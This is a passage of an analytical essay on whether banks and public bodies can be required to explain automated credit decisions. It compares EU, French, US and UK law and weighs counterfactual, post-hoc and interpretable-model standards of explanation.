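The judgment therefore requires much less than the impossibility proofs rule out. Rao's theorem about regulators concerns short explanations that match a system on every input, whereas the Court of Justice rejected even a complete description of one decision as the wrong kind of answer. The results about computational hardness provide little excuse either, because the judges did not require the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal. A bank could comply by running its own model twice, once with the applicant's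 actual data and once with some of that data changed.

The judgment does less to prevent a company from choosing a convenient explanation. Bordt and colleagues found that one refusal can have a hundred accurate counterfactuals, and the ruling doesn't specify which of them the applicant should hear. The bank must tell her which of her data it used, so it can't leave her district off the list if the model used it. But it might never tell her how the district affected the decision.

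### What happens to trade secrets

Under Austrian law, customers generally had no right of access to information if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law forbids such a rule, because a country can't decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between the right of access and the protection of trade secrets.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to personal data about other people, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. The customer may receive only part of the information, but the company's interest can't justify withholding all of it.

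EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known to people in the field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A bank might show that its scorecard's exact points qualify. It would have more trouble showing that the factors do, since people in banking generally know that missed payments count against an applicant. The authority could then let the applicant see the ten factors and her own points, but not the rest of the table. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so showing them the scorecard is less risky for the bank than publishing it.

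This procedure also lets the authority find out whether a bank is unable or unwilling to explain a decision. The bank keeps its model, whereas the French agency has to stop relying on the algorithm alone. The main disadvantage is that the procedure is slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won her first case, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to her.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

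CK's right depended on the decision being fully automated. The Court of Justice had interpreted this condition broadly in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score. But the rule does not cover a decision by a loan officer who considers the score and then reaches her own view.

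Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. If a decision has legal effects on someone or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organization that used the system, not the company that built it, must provide them.

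Article 86 has three exceptions. It doesn't apply to systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. Other EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, can exclude or restrict the right. And the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a customer refused by a fully automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR. The article itself has no exception for cost, complexity or impossibility. It also requires little, because the "main elements" of a decision could be quite few. A bank might argue that it need only tell the applicant that the model recommended refusal because of her debts and missed payments, and that the loan officer agreed.

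It is hard to say whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. It left Article 86 unchanged, and the general starting date stayed the same, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out. Formally, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August.

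However, the amendments delayed three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, which includes credit scoring.

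Even if she won that argument, the Act might not cover the bank's system. As amended, it covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its ensemble in 2024 could therefore remain outside the Act as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but the amendments set no such date for private banks. This gives a bank a reason to keep an old model that it can't explain well, since a more readable replacement introduced in 2028 would be subject to the new duty. For now, applicants in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR wherever it covers them.

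### United States: specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

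The required explanation is short. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender can therefore comply without revealing the points on its scorecard, and so has little reason to plead secrecy. The regulation makes only a minor concession to cost, allowing a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year to give its reasons orally.

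Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average. For the applicant with the scorecard, suppose the averages are as follows.

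| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 4 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Debts | 6 | 13 | 7 | 19 | 13 |

The first method ranks her payment record first, while the second ranks her debts first. With ten factors, this hardly matters because a letter listing four reasons would probably include both. With 400 inputs, the choice of method could determine which reasons the letter includes.

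In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded that lenders have the same duty to explain a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB also warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanation methods must be able to check the accuracy of the results, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

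The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, together with a later circular that told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those reasons did not fit the case. Both were among 67 documents that the Bureau withdrew that day through its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarizes the Bureau's reasons, which concerned guidance in general. The Bureau held that no one should rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that lawful guidance should return only if it made compliance less burdensome. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

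None of this changed what lenders must tell applicants. An Act of Congress and a regulation require lenders to give specific reasons, with no exception for technology that is hard to understand. The Bureau can't repeal either one by withdrawing a circular that interpreted them. A bank that uses an ensemble model and can't say why it refused an applicant still breaks the law, as it would have in 2022.

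The withdrawal changes a lender's risk of getting caught. The agency best placed to enforce the rule no longer supports its own interpretation, and in the same batch it withdrew a document setting out the states' authority to enforce federal consumer finance law. Refused applicants can still sue, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that the withdrawn documents remain useful in such cases. A judge doesn't have to follow the circular, but its reasoning stays close to the text of the Act, and a lender would struggle to find words there that support the opposite view. It is harder for an applicant to discover that the reasons in her letter are inaccurate, since she sees only the letter.

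### United Kingdom: a proposal the government declined

In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), a House of Lords select committee proposed a broader rule than the French one. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until someone found a solution. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were less powerful or accurate.

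The phrase "full and satisfactory" contains two different standards. No large model can produce a readable explanation that is full in the sense of reproducing everything the system does. Many systems, including the ensemble, could already meet the requirement if the explanation only had to satisfy the person affected.

The government did not adopt the proposal. In its reply that June, it warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter people from using AI, and that transparency could be prohibitively difficult for some techniques, such as deep learning. It wanted to weigh these drawbacks against the technology's benefits. The government did not separate practical limits from principled ones, since something can be prohibitively difficult today without being impossible. It also treated difficulty as a reason to ask for less explanation, whereas under the French and American approaches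 it is a reason to use a different system.

The committee's recommendation never had legal force. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the 2025 judgment in CK's case does not bind British courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions. Organizations must still tell people about these decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

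### Three answers to "impossible"

The binding rules in France, the EU and the United States treat the excuses as follows.

| Rule | "It costs too much" | "It's a secret" | "It's impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, for fully automated decisions by public bodies | No exception | The body may not rely on the algorithm alone | The body may not rely on the algorithm alone |
| GDPR, for fully automated decisions | Complexity is no excuse | An authority or court sees the secret and decides what the customer may see | The duty remains, but a counterfactual may satisfy it |
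| AI Act, Article 86 | No exception | Only exceptions found in other laws | The duty remains, but covers only the main elements |
| US credit law | Small lenders may explain orally | The lender must name the factors but not how they counted | No exception |

None of these rules lets an organization continue as before just because it claims an explanation is impossible. Legislators who take the claim seriously can forbid use of the system, require a simpler model or accept a lesser explanation.

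A ban is the easiest of these to justify when the state makes the decision. Officials may apply only the rules the law gives them, and they can't check whether an algorithm does so if they don't know what rules it follows. A ban also spares the court from deciding whether a limit is practical or principled, because the organization that chose the system bears the risk that nobody can explain it.

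The best argument against a ban is that whatever replaces the system may be worse. If the ensemble turns away fewer good borrowers than loan officers do, some applicants will lose loans because of a rule meant to protect them. The officers will give reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with stockings suggests that those reasons may be no more faithful than a language model's. A ban also puts honest banks at a disadvantage, because a bank that admits it can't explain its model has to stop using it, while one that sends every applicant a plausible letter can continue. Unless someone tests whether the letters match how the model decided, the ban may produce more unfaithful explanations instead of fewer opaque systems.

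Requiring a simpler model avoids much of this problem, because anyone can compare a letter with a scorecard. The House of Lords committee supported a power to require simpler models for safety-critical uses. The CFPB's circular would have had a similar effect, since a lender that gave up an unexplainable model would probably have replaced it with a simpler one. The case for requiring simpler models is strongest in lending based on ordinary financial records, where little accuracy would be lost if Rudin is right.

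But a regulator who requires a simpler model has to know that a good enough one exists, and any lost accuracy may harm some of the people who wanted the explanation. To find out whether one exists, the regulator could require the bank to test a short scorecard against its current model and publish the difference in errors before it may claim that explanation is impossible. None of the four binding rules requires this comparison.

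The Court of Justice took the third approach when it suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. A counterfactual gives the applicant something she can use, and nearly any lender can provide one at a reasonable cost. Legislators also don't have to predict which models will be explainable in five years, because courts can expect more under the same wording if better methods appear.

A company could choose whichever lesser explanation suits it. The information CK received pointed to the opposite of what had happened to her, and establishing this took an authority, several courts and an expert. A lesser explanation is therefore much more useful when someone outside the company can test it. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, which could include the results of running the company's model on altered applications. An authority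 that used this power routinely could check a sample of a bank's letters each year, so that applicants would not have to spend years in court to learn whether their letters were true.

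## What counts as an adequate explanation

Whether the bank can explain its refusal depends on what the applicant would accept as an explanation. If she wants to know one change that would have got her the loan, an engineer can find it by rerunning the ensemble of 500 trees. If she wants a single page that would let her work out the ensemble's decision on every possible customer, that page may not exist. The obstacle is practical in the first case and principled in the second.

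The table puts some proposed standards in rough order from weak to strong, with the main obstacle to meeting each one for the ensemble.

| What the applicant must receive | What stands in the way | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| The main factors in the refusal | An engineer's time | Practical |
| A change that would have reversed it | An engineer's time | Practical |
| The reason the bank approved someone similar | An engineer's time, and permission to use the other customer's data | Practical |
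| Evidence that the refusal may be wrong | Access to the model and to her own data | Practical |
| One page that matches the ensemble on every customer | The complexity of the ensemble | Principled for this model |
| Proof of whether she would have repaid | The bank never made the loan | Principled |

### Three questions about a decision

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* holds that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the output. The paper poses three questions that are useful for catching different mistakes: what the main factors were, what effect a change would have, and how similar cases were treated.

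A list of the main factors in a decision shows whether the decision-maker considered the right things. A judge deciding who gets custody of a child must consider the child's interests, and a prosecutor must not consider race. A bank that refuses someone a loan could tell her that her missed payments and her debts counted most. American credit law requires little more than this, but she still wouldn't know whether either factor was decisive, so she might pay off every debt and be refused again.

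When a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, asking whether changing it would have altered the decision is more useful than listing the factors considered. A bank may need an applicant's age to check that she is old enough to sign a contract, but it shouldn't turn her away for being 62. A list of factors that includes "age" doesn't distinguish between these uses, but an engineer can do so by rerunning the system with a different age.

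Asking why two similar cases came out differently tests consistency. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that a bank may treat income as decisive, but not that it should give income different weight in apparently similar cases. Suppose a neighbour with the same debts and missed payments got a loan, and the engineer found that the neighbour's 11 years in one job made the difference. The applicant could reasonably ask why 11 years in a job should outweigh two missed payments. None of the three questions covers this, because the answers show how the model used her data but not whether it should have used them that way.

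### The smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a standard based on what would have to change for the decision to be different. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. In general, the explanation has the form "the score was p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and it would have been p′ if they had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on and everything else had stayed the same". Ideally, the change in the variables is as small as possible.

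The idea of counterfactual explanation comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to explanation, so that q explains why someone believes p if she would not believe p if q were false. In one of their examples, a person trusts somebody more for being a Capricorn, which explains the trust but does not justify it. A counterfactual can likewise correctly explain a bad decision.

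Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a single counterfactual can't be expected to help with both contesting a decision and changing the next one. A loan applicant who wants to succeed next year needs to know about something she can change, such as her payment record, but to contest this year's refusal she needs to know about something that should not have counted, such as her ethnic origin, and people usually can't change such things. A bank could therefore give her good advice about her next application without telling her the best ground for contesting the refusal.

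The advice may also be hard to follow. Suppose the bank writes that it would have approved her with $3,000 more in savings. To save more, she might have to work longer hours or move somewhere cheaper. That would change other inputs too, and the counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same. Some researchers propose that explanations recommend actions instead, using a model of how one change leads to others. To do this well, the bank would need to know a lot about how her income, savings and spending affect each other.

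Checking forbidden factors one at a time can miss discrimination. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model rejects a job applicant. It would still have rejected her if she had been white or if she had been a man, but she would have got an interview if she had been a white man. With k attributes that each have one alternative, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two attributes, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote worry about this growth, but the worry seems exaggerated for a short list of attributes, because an engineer who can rerun the ensemble thousands of times a day could test all the combinations of ten in a morning.

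### Enough to contest a refusal

An applicant can understand why she was refused a loan and still be unable to challenge the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a woman who learns that a lender refused her because she had too little credit history and too much debt for her income. This explains the refusal but gives her no evidence that it was wrong, and the paper argues that researchers have confused explanation with such evidence. How much evidence she needs depends on her goal. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to make the bank review a refusal from evidence strong enough to overturn it, and they require only enough for a review.

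Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would justify overturning a decision, and prove that several common kinds of explanation are not enough to justify it. They assume that the decision-maker has a rule it believes in, such as a bank's rule of lending to anyone with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the bank's model gives an applicant a 75 percent chance, but 85 percent of people with her data would repay, then refusing her is a mistake by the bank's own rule, even if she would have defaulted.

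Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a woman a loan, then tells her that she would have got it if her debts had been 44 percent of her income instead of 45. She objects that the bank should treat her the same as a similar applicant at 44 percent. Even if she is right, this counterfactual shows only that the model is wrong about one of them, and the mistake may be approving the other applicant. Feature attributions have a similar weakness. If one shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, the model's estimates for people like her are probably wrong somewhere, but her own refusal could still be correct.

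This result concerns mistakes about who will repay. It takes the bank's principles for granted, so it doesn't weaken a complaint that the bank used a forbidden factor. One counterfactual may be enough for that complaint. Huang and Grote argue that a person whom the model would have accepted if he were white can demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn an ordinary refusal. One is proof that the bank had the wrong data. If the applicant's debts are really 35 percent of her income and the model would approve her at that figure, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To find such errors, she would have to see what the bank recorded and try out corrections on the model. Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, would give people a limited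 number of these trials. Another kind of evidence is facts that the model never had, such as a letter from her employer admitting that it paid her late in the months when she missed her payments.

She could also point to disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in these choices, and 65 refuse her while 35 approve her. At least 35 of the models are wrong, whichever decision her data warrant, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model drawn at random from this group has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about her, provided her data are correct.

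The 35 percent is the chance of an error before anyone knows which model the bank drew. It is not the probability that the bank was wrong to refuse the applicant, because she already knows that it drew one of the 65 models that refuse her, and if her data warrant a refusal, all 65 are right. The figure does show that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which seems a good enough reason for a review.

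All this evidence costs money and requires the bank's cooperation, but none of it requires anyone to understand the model's internal workings.

### Real reasons and rationalizations

A stricter standard is that an explanation must give the actual reasons for the decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that explainable AI often can't meet this standard. They criticize post-hoc methods such as LIME, which makes many altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original application. The bank then presents the formula as the explanation. Babic and Cohen call such methods "insincere-by-design" and their results "fool's gold", because reasons generated after a decision may have had nothing to do with it.

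Babic and Cohen think explanations of a complicated model's decisions are much less useful than they look. Several explanations can fit one decision, so a rejected applicant can't safely plan around any of them. She also can't tell whether anyone deserves blame, since people usually blame each other for their real motives and she doesn't know what led to the refusal. Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, such as shallow decision trees, even though these are sometimes less accurate. They would rather openly accept that loss of accuracy than pretend that a complicated model can be explained simply with nothing lost.

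Nobody disputes that the formula works differently from the ensemble and sometimes gives different answers. If it always gave the same answers, the bank could use the formula and discard the ensemble. But the objection that the formula therefore provides no real understanding also depends on the assumption that an account with these faults can't explain anything. Defenders of post-hoc methods reject this assumption because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false.

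A standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. This is false, but a student who learns the law understands something real about why a sealed can may burst in a fire. The false assumption even helps, because it shows that the attraction between molecules hardly matters under ordinary conditions. In the same way, a LIME formula might give the applicant's time at her address a weight of zero. The ensemble does use that input for some customers, but the zero correctly indicates that it makes no noticeable difference for people like her.

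This is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc explanations are worthless in principle. How far it protects a particular explanation depends on whether the person using it knows where it fails. Chemists know this about the gas law. A more accurate equation, named after the physicist van der Waals, includes a correction a for the attraction between molecules and a correction b for their size:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

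For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only 0.4 percent higher than the van der Waals equation. In a half-litre container, it gives a pressure about 25 percent higher. A chemist can therefore tell in advance when the ideal gas law is accurate enough to use.

An engineer at the bank can learn the same thing about an explanation by comparing it with the ensemble on altered applications. The analogy works for the engineer, but not for an applicant who receives one sentence with no information about its range. If the letter lists her debts as the reason, she may assume that paying them off will always help, although the explanation holds only for debts between 40 and 50 percent of her income. A better letter would state that range and how often the explanation agreed with the ensemble in tests. It would also confirm that the two agree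 on her application, because an explanation that is right about 96 percent of similar applicants doesn't help her if she is among the other 4 percent.

The incentives also differ. A chemist who picks the wrong gas law gets wrong results, whereas a bank may avoid a complaint by picking a formula that makes its decisions look good.

This standard creates a principled limit if "the actual reasons" means everything the ensemble computed, because no simpler account could meet it. If the phrase means the inputs that affected the decision about this applicant, an engineer can find them by experiment, and the limit is practical.

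### Asking for something else

Some critics think the demand for explainable AI is itself a mistake. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) points out that people have to explain only those decisions that call for it because of the harm they could do, and he thinks the same should apply to machines. An accurate weather forecast can be useful without an explanation, but a loan refusal needs one, so Robbins concludes that banks should not use opaque machine learning for loan decisions.

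A bank that knows it can consider payment records but not race may still need machine learning to set the points on its scorecard. This is a problem for Scott Robbins's argument, in "A Misdirected Principle with a Catch", that explanations would make machine learning redundant. He reasons that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that such people could program the rules by hand.

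Robbins also raises a problem for any right that people must invoke. If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan, she may not know that something has gone wrong and that she should ask for an explanation. Wachter and colleagues largely avoid this problem by proposing to give counterfactuals to everyone, including people whose applications succeed.

Other critics would replace explanations with evidence that the system works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, for example, base trust in computer simulations on the reliability of the process, so nobody has to follow every step. Huang and Grote describe how machine learning developers estimate reliability by testing a model on data kept out of its training. The test is the same however opaque the model is, so this standard avoids the principled limits. Experts do the testing and the public relies on them, much as people cross a bridge without checking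 the engineer's calculations.

A good track record can justify using a model, but it is weakest as evidence about the people the bank refuses. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has little direct evidence about everyone else. It could lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, but this would be expensive. The record is also reliable only if new customers resemble those in the test. Even if the bank knew that 30 percent of people like the applicant would have repaid, she couldn't use that to show she was one of them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that statistics can reveal discrimination that is invisible in any single case, but can't establish blame or innocence in a particular decision.

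Still others want the bank to justify its decisions instead of describing what caused them. For Huang and Grote, justification concerns the use of a model on the whole population, including whether it is accurate and fair and whether it predicts the right thing. Their example is health costs, which may be a poor measure of how much care people need. A bank's model might similarly predict late payments when the bank wants to know who will eventually repay. A completely faithful account of how the model reached one refusal could fail to reveal this mistake.

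But a justification can't fully replace an account of the causes. If the ensemble refused the applicant because of her district, the bank could still give sound reasons for refusing people with heavy debts, and she would never learn that her district was the cause.

### What reasons are for

The law has long required people to give reasons for their decisions. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of this requirement and asks whether explanations of automated decisions can serve them. The requirement makes officials decide more carefully, helps people challenge decisions, and treats both the official and the person affected as able to think for themselves. It also strengthens the official's authority, since people accept a decision more readily if they hear reasons for it.

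Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that the explanations given to users of AI systems serve only one purpose well, which is winning trust. A loan officer who knows she will have to explain her decision may look at the file again, but a model's output doesn't change because someone will explain it later. Methods such as SHAP produce clues that an expert has to interpret, so they are little help to an ordinary person disputing a decision. The researchers also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. But an explanation can still make people trust a system, whether or not it deserves their trust. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification that had no real content. They also cite a survey of hundreds of papers, which found that research on explanations had increasingly turned towards persuading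 users and winning their trust.

The warning about persuasion is serious. The argument about careful decisions is weaker, because people at the bank choose the model and its inputs. If they know that every letter will state whether the applicant's district changed the result, they may remove the district before sending the first letter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for some influence on designers but expect it to be small, and they call for more research on it. Their doubts about disputes also apply more to charts of feature scores than to counterfactuals. According to research that Huang and Grote cite, people learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past might have been different.

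Experiments could settle some of these questions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a study in which 48 people recruited online made parole decisions alone, with an AI system's help, and with that help plus an explanation based on a definition of fairness. The title states the main conclusion. The study was small, and the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so it tests how people respond to such information, not whether a real system could supply it accurately. The participants also made the decisions themselves, whereas an applicant contesting a refusal has the harder task of changing someone else's mind.

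The substitutes for explanation serve some of the law's purposes better than others. Publishing a track record encourages the bank to build a better model and earns it authority, but gives the applicant nothing to use in a dispute. A public justification makes the bank think about what it ought to predict and treats her as someone who can assess reasons, but doesn't address her case. Access to her own data and a few trial runs of the model would help her much more in challenging the decision. A readable model comes closest to serving all four purposes, since she can compare her letter with the rules, and the people who approved those rules have to defend them. Its main drawback is that it may perform much worse at some tasks, such as reading a covering letter.

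### Asking more of machines than of people

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often demand more transparency from AI than from human decision-makers. Huang and Grote report a similar complaint from critics of the right to explanation, who say the right requires far more openness than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice provides. On this view, a bank that replaced its loan officers with a model would face demands for transparency that the officers never faced.

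Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems and people to similar standards of explanation, at least for now. An AI system should be able to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to explain it. If the law demanded less of AI, organizations could avoid their obligations by having software make their decisions. If it demanded more, developers would have to spend money or accept worse performance to produce explanations that the law would not require from a person.

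Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, and some differences between people and machines support one. For example, the law doesn't make juries give reasons, partly because public pressure could push them towards popular but legally incorrect verdicts, a concern that doesn't apply to a model. An engineer can also rerun a model with one fact changed and everything else the same. Nobody can test a loan officer this way because she will remember the first file, and if asked for her reasons, she may be wrong about them.

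The complaint that AI is held to a higher standard than people is justified when people demand a record of every calculation in a language model, since nobody asks a loan officer for anything comparable. The complaint is much weaker against a demand that the bank rerun its model with altered inputs. No loan officer could provide an equivalent, but rerunning the model takes the bank little effort. Applicants also need this test more when a model makes the decision. Loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant refused by one may succeed with another, but the model will give her the same answer at every branch.
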